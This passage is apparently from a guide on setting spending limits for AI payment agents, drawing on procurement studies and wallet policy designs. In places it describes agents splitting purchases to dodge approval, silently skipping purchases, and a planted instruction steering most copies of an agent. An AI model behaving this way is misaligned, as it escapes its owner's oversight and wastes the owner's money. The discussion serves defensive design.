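Approvals can also make the goods more expensive. Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, ran an experiment with 600 procurement officers in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan. The officers bought everyday supplies for government offices, and an accounting office had to approve their purchases before sellers got paid. One group received more cash to spend without prior approval, and the experimenters limited the documents that the accounting office could demand from them. A second group could earn bonuses for good performance, a third had both changes, and a control group had neither.

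Autonomy alone lowered purchase prices by about 9%, with no loss of quality. Prices fell most where the accounting office tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Sellers who expect to wait months for their money have good reason to charge more. Where the accounting office was prompt, extra autonomy had little effect on prices, but bonuses worked better.

Before changing an approval threshold, an owner should therefore check how quickly the reviewer responds. If the research firm's bookkeeper answers within minutes, raising the threshold saves only review time. If answers take days, raising it may also get the firm better prices, or at least keep the agent working.

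VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article on the Punjab experiment, argues for giving officials more freedom and auditing their purchases rigorously afterwards. This approach suits a government whose officers stay in their posts and can lose them, but it suits AI agents less well because stablecoin payments are final and an agent has no job to lose.

### Contracts just below the limit

Governments also set thresholds for much larger purchases. Purchases above a threshold usually have to follow a stricter procedure, which involves more than a second person's approval. Buyers respond by keeping contracts just under the threshold, so a chart of contracts by value has a spike below it and a gap above.

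US federal officials can award contracts below a set threshold using informal quotations. Above it, they generally have to write an evaluation plan, score formal proposals and handle any protests from losing firms. The government raised this threshold from $100,000 to $150,000 in the 2011 financial year, and the spike in contracts just below it moved too. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) compared the contracts awarded after the change with an estimate of what officials would have bought under the old limit. The higher limit led to about 4,100 extra contracts and more than $500 million in extra spending a year. Part of the increase came from contracts that officials would otherwise have trimmed to fit the old limit, but about two thirds came from purchases they would not have made.

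Under the lighter rules, cost overruns also fell by 32% and delays by 7% on contracts between $100,000 and $150,000. These figures measure how smoothly contracts ran, not the quality of what the government bought. However, Carril found that in a sample of IT projects, contracts that ran more smoothly also tended to deliver better products.

In Carril's model, complying with the stricter procedure costs an average of $12,800 per contract, and the best threshold is $345,000. By the break-even reasoning in the previous section, the procedure is worthwhile on a $345,000 contract only if it saves at least 3.7% of the price. The best threshold is high partly because, by the model's estimate, officials who share their agency's goals handle more than 82% of purchases.

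#### Where discretion helped favoured firms

A 2006 Czech reform let officials choose at least five firms to invite to bid for smaller contracts, instead of opening the competition to everyone. For construction, the limit was an estimated value of 20 million koruna, about $1 million. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2016) studied more than 45,000 purchases from before and after the reform. They found that estimated values clustered just below the new limits, and calculated that officials had manipulated about 11% of the contracts awarded through the simpler procedure.

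In construction, firms with untraceable owners became about three times as likely to win contracts just under the limit. Their prices on these contracts were about nine percentage points higher, relative to the official estimate, than those of firms with known owners. Palguta and Pertold had no data on quality or administrative savings, so they couldn't say whether the reform did more harm than good.

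The Czech government halved the procurement threshold for construction contracts in 2012, according to IDEA's *What does (a lack of) transparency in public procurement lead to?* (2016). Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) examined that change and another in 2016. They found that contracts clustered just below the thresholds before and after the reforms, and that limiting officials' discretion lowered final prices.

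In 2011, Hungary introduced a similar rule for contracts other than construction. Contracts under 25 million forints (about $90,000) could use a simpler procedure with at least three invited firms. *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2017) estimates that this procedure raised prices by 6% to 8% and led officials to choose firms that were 10% to 12% less productive. It also finds that officials were willing to give up more of a contract's value to stay under the limit when a firm connected to the governing party was bidding. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024), also finds higher prices, less productive contractors and gains for connected firms. Atlatszo, a Hungarian investigative news outlet, found bids one forint below the limit.

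The results from Italy are more favourable. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, by Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, found that officials who could choose which firms to invite to bid hired the same firms more often, but the public works turned out no worse and possibly better. *Rules, Discretion and Corruption in Procurement*, by Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, used confidential records of corruption investigations and found a link between discretion and corruption only when the procedure also limited competition. *Procurement with Manipulation* found that officials who got around a threshold often did so to improve the outcome, and that a reform that reduced this manipulation made results worse.

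Much of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from differences in how officials used their discretion. In Carril's model, the best American threshold is more than double the actual one, because most officials there seem to want what the government wants. Szucs's simulations put the best Hungarian threshold at around 6 million forints, about a quarter of the actual one, because officials were using their discretion to help connected firms. The right limit can therefore differ between groups of spenders even when they buy similar things.

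### Split purchases on government cards

Buyers can get around a limit by splitting a purchase into smaller ones. Carril found little sign of this among large contracts, because the spike in contracts below the threshold looked almost the same for offices that had bought only once from a given firm that year. Szucs also concluded that splitting was not the main form of manipulation in Hungary. Splitting appears to be more common with payment cards, perhaps because a second card payment takes seconds while a second contract requires more paperwork.

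VA OIG, the inspector general's office of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, audited one of the department's health care systems and found 178 split purchases worth about $425,000. Staff had also made 57 other purchases, worth about $139,000, that exceeded the micro-purchase limit outright.

FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes how staff split purchases at one of the department's medical centres. A cardholder bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900, just under the $3,000 limit, and bought another 16 from the same seller 22 minutes later. Someone else split an order for three copier rentals into three payments within four minutes. The auditors estimated that about 100 of 5,100 purchases at the centre were improper because of splitting, and blamed managers who didn't monitor the cardholders properly.

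An audit of the department's 2019 spending flagged about 226,000 potential split purchases worth more than $560 million, FEDweek reported. That would be about 11% of the $5 billion that staff spent by card, but the purchases were flagged by computer matching of records, and many may be legitimate. In April 2026, the Municipality of Anchorage's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* also reported several cases in which city employees had split transactions to get around a card's limit.

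Most of this is probably not theft. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* found little evidence of potential fraud in small purchases across the US government, although 22% of the transactions in its sample lacked complete records of their approval. In another VA OIG review, staff had been buying restroom supplies properly under a contract. After the contract expired, they still needed the supplies and kept buying them from the same seller through 18 split purchases, worth about $73,000.

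### Small consumer payments

European banks and card issuers normally have to verify an online payer by two independent means, such as a password and a code on the payer's phone. Payment law calls this strong customer authentication. Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 lets providers skip it for remote payments of up to €30, but they must require it again after either €100 of spending or five payments since the last full check. The provider can choose which of the two to count.

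Whether the issuer counts payments or money matters little to a person who buys a few things a week, but it matters a great deal to an agent. Suppose the research firm's agent paid two euro cents by card for each of its 400 daily data requests. If the issuer counted payments, every sixth request would need a full check, or about 67 a day. If it counted money, the agent could go more than 12 working days between checks. Counting money also gives better protection here, since a thief with the card details could take only a little over €100, compared with €150 in five payments of €30 if the issuer counted payments.

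The same regulation has an exemption for larger payments that ties the limit to a provider's measured fraud rate. If the provider's other risk checks find nothing suspicious, it may skip strong authentication on remote card payments up to these amounts:

| Largest exempt payment | Maximum fraud rate | Expected fraud on a payment of that size |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 13 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 15 cents |
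| €500 | 0.01% | 5 cents |

This resembles the break-even formula, in which a lower chance of a bad payment justifies a higher threshold. A provider loses the exemption if its fraud rate stays above the maximum for two consecutive quarters. An agent wallet could have a similar rule, but only a large operator would have enough data to apply it. The research firm makes about 50 larger purchases a year, so it would need more than 40 years without a bad one to be 95% confident that its rate of bad purchases was below 0.13%.

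Strong authentication seems to reduce fraud. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the authentication requirement may not apply. Some of that gap may exist because criminals prefer to work from abroad.

Sellers also lose some orders because the check makes some buyers give up partway through. If it drives away 2% of buyers from a €30 order with a €6 profit, the seller loses an average of 12 cents in profit per order. At a fraud rate of 0.13%, expected fraud is about 4 cents per order, so the seller would do better without the check even if the check stopped every fraud. An agent won't abandon an order out of impatience, but it may have to wait for its owner to wake up and approve the payment.

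EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a new Payment Services Regulation, which will replace much of the law behind these rules. It has a transition period, and providers still apply the 2018 limits.

#### India's limits on delegated payments

India has limits for payments that the customer isn't there to confirm. For a recurring charge, such as a subscription, the customer completes a full check when setting up the mandate. The Reserve Bank of India then allows later charges of up to ₹15,000 (under $200) without another check, or up to ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund investments and credit card bills. The customer must receive a notice at least 24 hours before each charge and can cancel the charge. This is the cancellable delay described in the previous section, and it suits the same predictable bills.

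India's instant bank payment system, UPI, lets one person delegate payments to another through a feature called UPI Circle, which is unrelated to the company that issues USDC. The account holder can choose to approve each payment or let the other person pay alone, up to ₹5,000 at a time and ₹15,000 a month. The limits were designed for relatives and household staff, but an agent's owner faces the same choice between approving every payment and setting a spending limit. Because of the monthly cap, someone who splits a ₹30,000 purchase into six ₹5,000 payments can make only three of them alone in a month.

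Europe's exemption for recurring payments covers only a series of payments of the same amount to the same recipient, whereas an Indian mandate can allow the amount to vary up to a maximum. An agent's data bill changes from day to day, so the Indian version would suit it better.

### Which lessons apply to AI agents?

An agent can't spend a bribe and has no relatives to favour. That removes the main reason to fear discretion in the Czech and Hungarian studies, but a seller can still manipulate an honest agent into the same overpriced purchase a dishonest official would make. The Italian results suggest keeping some competition between sellers, for example by having the agent obtain three prices before a $40 purchase. An allowlist protects against unknown sellers but also reduces competition, so the owner should choose the sellers on it. Favouritism was easy in the Czech system because officials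 could choose both the bidders and the estimated value.

Splitting is a more direct concern because it requires no bad motive. Suppose the research firm has a $200 approval threshold and its agent needs a $540 dataset, which the seller also offers as three regional files at $180 each. The agent can buy the files separately without approval and finish the report tonight. It may not see this as a way around the rule, just as the staff who needed restroom supplies may have thought they were doing their jobs. An owner can test for splitting by setting up a similar purchase with a cooperative seller and seeing what the agent does.

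Agents can also split purchases much faster than people. The cardholder who bought the bed cables took 22 minutes to place the second order, long enough for an attentive manager to notice. An agent could buy all three files within seconds, so the policy engine needs to add up related payments before it signs the next one.

The federal auditors' method would not work well for this, because it found duplicate payments by looking for transactions with the same date, seller, card and amount, and the research firm's agent makes hundreds of matching two-cent payments every day. A better rule adds up what the agent has paid each seller over the past few days and compares the total with the approval threshold. The data requests come to $8 a day, far below the $200 threshold, while the second regional file would bring the total to $360 and trigger a request for approval. An agent could still divide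 a purchase among several sellers, which is one reason to cap total spending too.

Unlike human buyers, agents can be copied. If a firm runs ten copies of an agent with a $200 limit each, together they can spend $2,000 on one project without asking anyone, so all the copies should draw on one shared total. The copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. Carril's case for a higher threshold relies on most officials being honest, which a government with thousands of them can expect. Ten copies of one model may all be trustworthy at first, but a message that fools one of them can fool all of them.

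A threshold can distort an agent's choices even if the agent never breaks a rule. An agent told to avoid delays might buy a mediocre dataset for $195 instead of a good one for $230 that needs approval, or skip the purchase and not mention it. Federal officials trimmed and dropped purchases similarly. The agent's owner would see no approval request in either case, so it is worth asking the agent to list the purchases it decided against.

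A company with thousands of agent payments could use the economists' method and look for a cluster of payments just below its threshold. If the threshold is $200, a cluster at $199 might only reflect popular prices, but if the company raises the threshold to $300 and the cluster moves to just below $300, the threshold is the likely cause. Sellers may be responsible for the cluster rather than the agent. In Hungary, some of the bids just under the limit came from firms that knew the limit, and a seller who learns that an agent can pay $200 without approval has a reason to quote $199. The owner should therefore keep the threshold out of anything the agent might show to sellers.

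## Which limits bound spending when no human is asked?

Nobody checks a payment below the approval threshold before it goes out, so the most an owner can lose through these payments depends on the wallet's other limits. Whether those limits hold often depends on small details, such as when a day starts or whether a pending payment counts toward the limit.

### Limits on how much the agent spends

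The simplest limit is the balance of the agent's wallet. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* describes the balance as a hard ceiling that applies whatever the other rules allow, and recommends keeping only a working budget in the wallet and topping it up on a schedule. A small balance limits the damage from theft, misread amounts and loops, but not how fast it happens, so an agent can lose a week's money in a minute. The limit also rises whenever someone else pays into the wallet, as strangers did with Lobstar Wilde's.

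In Wang's design, a policy can also set a minimum balance for the wallet. A payment that would take the wallet below that minimum cannot go through automatically under that policy. The research firm could use this to reserve money for a bill due on Friday.

A cap per payment catches a single large error. Fireblocks suggests 1 USDC or less for x402 purchases, and Coinbase lets its agents pay at most 5 USDC at a time for data. Coinbase's agents can lower that maximum for a particular request but can't raise it. Such a cap does little against a payer who splits a large sum. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a company whose 50 purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often they could order. An attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer got all of it past these limits, while a limit on the company's total exposure let through only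 $459,000.

A period cap limits the total an agent can spend in a set time, however it splits that total into payments. But the agent can still spend the whole cap within seconds, as Wang acknowledges. A limit on the number of payments slows the spending and is often the first limit to stop an agent stuck in a payment loop. In one example from Cobo's *Pact policies and completion conditions*, an agent can make at most five transfers an hour and 20 a day.

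Loops are a common way for agents to run up costs. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 110 reports about agents without effective budgets, 63 of them confirmed overruns. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 reports. In the costliest case, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Khan searched public bug trackers for such problems, so the collection can't show how often they happen. Most of the reports concern bills for running AI models, not payments from wallets.

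A limit on the number of payments does not cap the total amount spent. Khan also tested agent software that limited only the number of steps, and it exceeded a dollar cap by up to 1,395% of the cap because some steps cost far more than others.

### Limits on where the money goes

An allowlist of recipients protects against theft better than the other limits, because a thief's address won't be on it. It doesn't prevent the agent from overpaying an approved seller or buying the same thing twice.

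Circle distinguishes between the contracts an agent may call and the recipients it may pay, and owners can easily set up the wrong kind of list. Circle recommends a spending limit and a list of contracts, but ordinary transfers don't require the USDC contract to be on that list, so they can go to any address unless the owner also adds a recipient list. If the USDC contract is on the contract list, the agent can also give anyone a token approval, which lets them withdraw USDC, unless a recipient rule prevents this.

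Coinbase chooses the sellers for the owner. Its agents can buy x402 data only from a catalogue that includes Exa and Nansen. This is simple and fairly safe, but the research firm couldn't use it to pay a seller of its own choice.

Limits on assets and contracts prevent an agent from trading the firm's dollars for something volatile or using an unfamiliar program. Cobo lets an owner list the permitted blockchains, tokens, contracts and contract functions. If the owner lists the USDC contract without specifying a function, the agent can use all of the contract's functions, including the one that grants token approvals. Circle's spending limits count only USDC and the euro stablecoin EURC, so the owner shouldn't keep other tokens in the wallet.

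### Limits that end the agent's authority

An expiry date protects an owner who forgets to withdraw a permission. Base gives each of its spend permissions, which let one address spend from another account, a start and an end time. Cobo requires at least one condition that ends the agent's authority, such as a number of payments, a total amount or a length of time. In one example, authority ends after 12 transactions or 90 days, whichever comes first. The condition on total spending takes effect once spending reaches the chosen amount, so the final payment could apparently push the total above it. For example, an agent that has spent $990 of a $1,000 limit could pay another $40, bringing the total to $1,030. A separate period cap would prevent this.

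Trading agents can also be set to stop after a given loss, and The Paypers gives the example of a 5% fall in a Coinbase portfolio. Such a stop reacts only after money has been lost. In Mohammadi's simulation, losses reached 1.03 times the level the company could tolerate when the stop had instant information, and 2.2 times that level when the information arrived 50 time steps late.

A loss limit suits trading because market prices soon reveal a loss. It is less useful for purchases because spending $40 reduces the balance by the same amount whether the money was wasted or well spent. A purchasing agent could instead stop after several refused payments in a row, which usually mean something has gone wrong.

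### When does the day start?

A period cap that resets at a fixed time can let through twice its amount around the reset. Suppose the research firm sets a cap of $60 a day, and the count resets at midnight. An attacker who takes over the agent at 11.50 p.m. can spend $60 before midnight and another $60 just after it.

A rolling window avoids this by adding up the payments made in the 24 hours before each new request. After spending $60 at 11.50 p.m., the attacker has to wait until 11.50 p.m. the next day. Cobo offers rolling windows of one hour, 24 hours, seven days and 30 days.

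A rolling daily cap of $60 still renews each day. If an attack starts at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, the attacker can spend $60 each evening from Friday to Sunday, or $180 in all. If the cap reset at midnight, the attacker could spend $240, because the period touches four calendar days. Adding a rolling seven-day cap of $100 would limit the loss to $100. In Mohammadi's simulation, a budget that reset at the end of each window let through 72% of an attack spread over three windows.

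Spending limits on a blockchain generally use fixed windows. A contract can enforce such a limit by storing a running total and the time of the last reset. An exact rolling window requires a record of each recent payment, which costs more to store and check. Safe's allowance module, Base's spend permissions and MetaMask's periodic delegations all use fixed windows.

An owner can reduce the problem by choosing a shorter period. An allowance of $24 a day permits up to $48 in 24 hours, but an allowance of $1 an hour permits at most $25, because a 24-hour stretch touches at most 25 hourly periods. The hourly allowance works for steady spending such as data requests but would block the purchase of a $40 dataset. Candide's *How to Enable Spend Permissions with the Allowance Module* also describes a setting that aligns the periods with a chosen time. The firm could set the allowance to reset at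 10 a.m., when somebody is more likely to notice a burst of payments than at midnight.

Some systems combine rolling and calendar limits. Wang's design uses rolling limits for the day and week but a calendar limit for the month. Its sample limits are 2,000 units a week and 5,000 a month. The monthly limit alone would allow 10,000 units in a short time, 5,000 just before the reset and 5,000 just after, but the weekly limit caps spending at 2,000 in any seven days.

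Replacing a limit can also reset the agent's recorded spending. According to MetaMask's *Allowance exceeded*, its contracts record spending separately for each delegation and identify each delegation by a hash of its terms. A new delegation with different terms therefore starts from zero. If the owner forgets to disable the old one, the agent can spend under both.

### Payments still in progress

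A payment should count towards the cap before it settles. Suppose the firm has spent $15 of its $60 cap when two copies of the agent each ask to buy a $40 dataset at once. If the wallet checks both requests against the $15 already spent, each appears to bring the total to $55, so the wallet approves both and the total reaches $95.

The wallet can prevent this by reserving the amount as part of the check. It should approve a payment only if

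settled payments + reserved payments + new payment ≤ cap.

The first request then reserves $40, and the second fails because the total would be $95. The check and reservation must happen as one step, with no other request handled in between.

Khan tested a shared budget of 60 units with three AI processes that made calls costing 23 units each. Without a lock, all three passed the budget check before any of them had recorded its spending, and they spent 69 units in each of 30 trials. With a lock and reservations, no trial exceeded the budget. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the fault works but don't measure how often it occurs in practice.

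The locked version allowed only one of the three calls, although two would have fitted. It reserved 31 units for each call because the exact cost wasn't known in advance. An x402 seller states the price before the agent pays, so a wallet can usually reserve the exact amount.

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system for agent payments that counts only settled or used payments when it checks the daily budget. MetaMask adds a transaction to its 24-hour total once the wallet has submitted it successfully, according to its *Outflow policy*. In both systems, requests that arrive at the same moment could each pass the check against the same total and together exceed the limit, unless something else ensures they are processed one at a time.

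#### When to release a reservation

If a payment request times out, the agent may not know whether the seller received the money. Releasing the money reserved for that payment too early would let the agent spend the same part of the cap twice. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proposes keeping the amount reserved until there is proof of what happened. A receipt turns the reservation into spending, while proof that no payment was made releases it. If the outcome can never be established, the amount stays charged to the budget.

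Wang's software applies a strict version of this rule. It releases a reservation only if signing fails, because an agent could submit a signed payment at any later time. With x402, the wallet could safely release the money once the signed payment has expired and the blockchain shows that nobody used it. A Safe signature doesn't expire, so the reservation would have to stay until another transaction used the same sequence number.

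The agent must also avoid paying twice when it retries. Coinbase tells agents to create a unique identifier for each payment and reuse it after a timeout, because a new one can place a second hold on the money. APEX returns the original result if the agent repeats a payment with the same identifier.

### What counts as spending?

#### Token approvals and signed messages

A cap also has to count token approvals, even though they move no money at first. Circle counts the full amount of a USDC or EURC approval when the agent submits it. An agent that needs $5 for a trade but approves $50 uses up $50 of its limit, so it should approve only what the trade requires.

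Under Circle's policies, new limits do not cancel old approvals. If the agent approved a spender for $500 last week and the firm sets a $60 daily cap today, that spender can still take the $500 tomorrow. The owner has to revoke old approvals before relying on a new cap.

An agent can also authorize a withdrawal by signing a message. MetaMask excludes such signatures from its 24-hour total. Cobo can limit how many messages an agent signs, but it doesn't keep a running total of the money those messages authorize. This matters for x402, where an agent pays by signing a message. The firm should check whether its wallet counts these payments as transfers or only as signatures.

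Cobo's rules can also check the contents of each message, which can limit spending indirectly. If an agent can sign at most 500 messages in 24 hours, and each can authorize no more than five cents, the agent can spend at most $25 in that period.

#### Tokens with changing prices

A dollar cap on any other token can only be applied if the token's price is known. If no price is available, Coinbase refuses a trading order that a limit applies to. This is safer than skipping the limit, as Cobo does. MetaMask advises owners to rely on allowlists when it can't track an outflow reliably.

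Wang avoids relying on prices by setting a separate limit for each token on each blockchain. No combined cap applies, so limits of 500 USDC a day on Base and 500 on Ethereum allow 1,000 USDC a day in total. A payment can't pass a policy that has no limit for the asset being spent.

#### Fees, swaps and refunds

Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it and excludes fees, so the final cost can exceed the spending limit. An agent buying at the market price can avoid this by specifying how many dollars to spend instead of how much of the asset to buy. Coinbase also exempts orders that close a position, so that the limit doesn't trap the owner in a losing trade.

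Network fees need their own limit because an agent often pays them in a different currency from the one it spends. A loop of failed transactions could use up a wallet's ETH without moving any USDC. Most x402 payments avoid this problem because the facilitator pays the fee, so the agent's wallet doesn't need to hold ETH.

Swaps can use up a cap even though the owner still has the money. In MetaMask's example, an agent exchanges 10 USDC for ETH and then the ETH for DAI, another stablecoin. MetaMask counts the two swaps as $20 of outflow. This is cautious, but it could stop an active trading agent early.

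If a seller refunds $40, the owner may want the agent to be able to spend that $40 again. The wallet should restore that amount under the cap only if it can match the refund to the original payment. Otherwise, any deposit, including the owner's weekly top-up, could let the agent spend more than the cap allows. With a rolling window, ignoring refunds is simpler because the original payment eventually drops out of the total.

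### A cap for all of an owner's agents

Several copies of an agent, each within its own limit, can together spend far more than the owner meant to risk. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes solving this by recording all spending in one ledger or by dividing the budget into separate quotas.

The problem grows with the number of agents. In Mohammadi's simulation, the company could tolerate losses of up to $250,000 in a trading day. A sudden rise in a supplier's prices gave all its agents a reason to buy at once, and every order was within the individual limits.

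| Number of agents | Average losses with individual limits only, compared with what the company could tolerate |
|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times |

With a shared budget, losses averaged about half the tolerated amount at every fleet size. The multiples depend on the demand and order sizes that Mohammadi assumed, but any fleet with only individual limits can spend more as it grows. Mohammadi also examined public test records of agents that encountered the same planted instruction while working on different tasks. On average, 84% of them took the same outside action, so one message could plausibly affect most of a fleet.

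A shared budget can block routine purchases. It allowed all of them before the price rise but only 14% during it, and later purchases had to wait for the budget to renew. One agent can also use up the whole budget. When Mohammadi also limited each agent to 5% of the shared budget, the most that colluding agents could move fell from $459,000 to $200,000.

Per-agent quotas are simpler than a shared limit because agents don't have to check a common ledger for each payment. Fireblocks recommends a separate wallet for each agent or team, so a compromised agent can't spend another's funds. The company's total spending limit is then the sum of the wallet balances. But one agent may run out of money while another has plenty.

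*Agent Contracts* (2026) reduces this problem by holding back 10% to 15% of the total and returning unused quotas to a common pool. If the research firm had $80 for ten agents and held back 10%, each agent would get $7.20. An agent that finished its work for $5 would return $2.20, bringing the pool to $10.20.

Agents that create other agents need the same accounting. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, a new agent's allowance comes out of its creator's. Until the developers fixed it, the system accepted negative amounts, so an agent could gain $50 by giving another agent minus $50. Wang's design also charges each sub-agent's payments to the budget of the agent above it, which keeps the whole group within one limit.

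### How do rules combine?

Cobo applies every limit, while Wang's design allows a payment if any one policy permits it, so the same rules can produce different results. Suppose the research firm first allowed its agent to pay any listed seller up to $500, and later added a rule that caps payments to listed dataset sellers at $50. If the agent asks to pay one of those sellers $180, Cobo would block the payment and Wang's design would allow it.

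Cobo's engine first finds every rule that covers the payment, which here includes both rules. The older rule allows the $180 payment, but the newer one blocks it. One block overrides any approval, so the agent cannot pay. If neither rule had blocked the payment but one had required a review, the owner would have had to decide.

In Wang's design, the $180 payment fails the newer policy, so the engine tries the older one. If the payment passes that policy's remaining checks, the wallet sends it without human approval.

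| Request | Cobo's rules | Wang's rules |
|---|---|---|
| $40 to a listed dataset seller | Pays | Pays |
| $180 to a listed dataset seller | Refuses | Pays |
| $600 to a listed dataset seller | Refuses | Asks the owner |
| $40 to an unlisted seller | Refuses | Asks the owner |

The last row shows that the designs also differ in how they handle a payment that no rule covers. Cobo refuses it, so if the firm forgot to write a rule for a purchase, the purchase fails and no money leaves. Wang's design sends the payment to the owner for approval. MetaMask's *Trading modes* recommends a similar mode, in which payments outside the allowlists or above the 24-hour limit wait for the owner's approval. Such a limit caps what the agent can spend unattended, but total spending can exceed it because a tired owner can approve more.

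Wang's approach makes it easy to grant separate permissions, such as up to $100 for one seller and $20 for another, but the owner has to remember to withdraw old ones. Under Cobo's approach, a new rule can allow payments that no rule covered before, but it can't override another rule's refusal. This makes Cobo's approach safer for an agent that spends unattended. Circle likewise applies the stricter amount when an owner has set both a general limit and a limit for one blockchain.

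However, broad restrictions block exceptions. If the firm capped every payment at $50, a separate rule permitting the $3,000 licence would have no effect. Each cap should therefore apply only to the sellers it is meant for.

### Testing a full set of rules

The research firm might combine these limits as follows, resolving conflicts as Cobo does. The amounts are illustrative, and the licence stays in the wallet that needs a human co-signer.

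| Limit | Rule |
|---|---|
| Balance | $130, topped up by the owner on Mondays |
| Asset | Payments in USDC on Base, with no token approvals |
| Data requests | Three listed sellers, up to $0.05 each, with no more than 100 requests in any hour and $12 in any 24 hours |
| Datasets | Two other listed sellers, up to $50 each, with no more than two purchases in any seven days |
| All copies of the agent | $60 in any 24 hours, including reserved payments |
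| Expiry | End of the quarter |
| Anything else | Refused |

On a day when the agent has already spent $8 on data requests, the wallet would respond like this:

| Request | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $40 for a dataset from a listed seller | Pays | The day's total would be $48 |
| $2 for a two-cent data request | Refuses | Above the $0.05 cap |
| $400 for a $40 dataset | Refuses | Above the $50 cap |
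| $48 for a $40 dataset | Pays | Within every limit |
| $5 for a report from a new supplier | Refuses | The supplier is on neither list |

The mistyped amounts show why using the same cap for every purchase isn't enough. A general cap of $50 would have let the agent pay $2 for a two-cent request. The separate caps still miss smaller errors, such as overpaying for a dataset by $8. The wallet could catch these too by comparing the payment with the seller's quoted price.

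The allowlist blocks payment to the new supplier even if the supplier is honest and the $5 report is exactly what the agent needs. The agent has to use another source or ask the owner to add the supplier.

The hourly limit on the number of payments slows the losses from an agent stuck in a loop. Suppose a fault makes the agent pay for the same two-cent request every two seconds, starting on a morning when it has spent nothing in the previous 24 hours. The hourly limit stops it after 100 payments, which cost $2 and take just over three minutes. The loop can resume as earlier payments pass out of the one-hour window, so it reaches the $12 cap after about five hours. Without the hourly limit, it would reach the cap in 20 minutes. Either way, the firm loses $12 and the agent can't make legitimate data requests until earlier payments pass out of the 24-hour window, but the hourly limit gives somebody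 most of a working day to notice the fault.

A listed seller could also raise its price from two cents to three. The agent's 400 daily requests would then cost $12 a day, which is exactly the limit, so no payment would be refused and the firm would pay an extra $1,000 over 250 working days.

These rules also don't check whether the firm wants what the agent buys. The agent could buy two irrelevant $40 datasets every week, spending about $4,160 a year when the firm expects to spend $1,920 on datasets. It could also pay for data that never arrives. Coinbase warns that a successful payment doesn't guarantee usable data from the seller. To find such purchases, someone has to compare the payments with the firm's orders and the files it received. The owner could do this each Monday before topping up the wallet.

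## How large should the limits be?

A limit should protect money the owner can't spare without stopping work the owner wants. The owner should start from the loss they could bear if the agent misspent all the money it can access. Coinbase similarly advises traders to create a separate portfolio for the agent and fund it only with what they are willing to risk.

### The worst case

Let B be the balance of the agent's wallet, R the automatic top-ups that could arrive before somebody stops the agent, C the period cap, and n the number of periods in which the agent can spend before then. The most the owner can lose is

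min(B + R, C × n).

The count of periods runs until somebody has revoked the agent's authority, which may be some time after they notice a problem.

Suppose an agent can spend $50 a day and its owner checks the account once a week. An attacker who takes over just after a check can spend $50 on each of seven days, or $350. If the cap resets at midnight, a week that begins at noon includes parts of eight calendar days, so the loss can reach $400. Keeping only $200 in the wallet limits the loss to $200 in either case, unless the wallet refills automatically.

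The formula assumes that the wallet checks each payment before making it. Khan describes a budget tool for AI model calls that receives the cost of a call only after the call returns, so it can stop only the next one. With a limit like that, the owner should add the largest possible single payment to each period's cap in the formula. The formula also leaves out money that somebody could withdraw under an old token approval.

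If M is the most the owner could afford to lose and n is the number of days between checks, the daily cap can be at most M/n. Suppose the research firm could afford to lose $200 and checks once a week. Its cap would be about $28 a day, but the agent needs $48 on a day when it buys a dataset as well as its usual data. The firm could check more often, have a person approve the datasets, or keep no more than $200 in the wallet. The last option is the simplest, and it works even if nobody checks.

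### Noticing sooner

With weekly checks, halving the $50 daily cap reduces the worst-case loss from $350 to $175. Keeping the cap and checking every day reduces it to $50, or $100 if the cap resets at midnight. The lower cap would also block every $40 dataset purchase, which daily checks would still allow. A one-minute check costs 67 cents a day if the owner's time costs $40 an hour.

A check may miss an attack, though. If each weekly check has a 50% chance of revealing an attack, one attack in 16 will get past four checks. By then, the attacker could have taken $1,400 if the wallet held that much.

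An automatic alert can replace some of the checking. Suppose the wallet messages the owner whenever the day's spending passes $20. An attacker could avoid the alert by taking $20 a day for six days, then take the full $50 on the seventh, $170 in total. If the owner responds to the alert the same day, the worst case is about the same as with half the cap, but the agent can still buy a $40 dataset. The owner would get an alert for that purchase and recognise it.

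### How much does the agent need?

Published averages are a poor guide to an agent's ordinary spending. *The Web4 Agent Economy* counted 11.6 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days. The average buyer made about 689 payments of 5.5 cents each, or $38 a month. But in Ling and colleagues' longer study, 112 of nearly 492,000 paying wallets made more than half of all payments, so few buyers are likely to be close to the average.

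A trial with a small balance gives a better estimate. Suppose the research firm records its agent's data spending for 20 working days and finds a daily average of $8 and a maximum of $10.60. If the days differ only by random variation, the next day has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding that maximum, so a cap of $10.60 would interrupt the agent about once a month. The firm's $12 cap leaves a little more room. A new client or a rush before a deadline would make the days less alike, so the trial should include a busy week.

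An agent whose tasks vary needs a wider margin. The best measurements are of coding agents' use of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive run of a task generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that identical runs differed by only about a third, but it cites earlier work in which two runs differed by a factor of 30.

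The second study also found that one test run costing 11 cents predicted an agent's spending on an unfamiliar task, under different instructions and settings, with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without any measurement. Purchases may vary differently from tokens, but an agent that takes more steps will often buy more data. Before setting a budget for a new kind of report, the firm could have the agent produce one and see what the data costs. If it costs $6, a $12 budget for the next report would cover twice that amount.

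### When a budget blocks ordinary work

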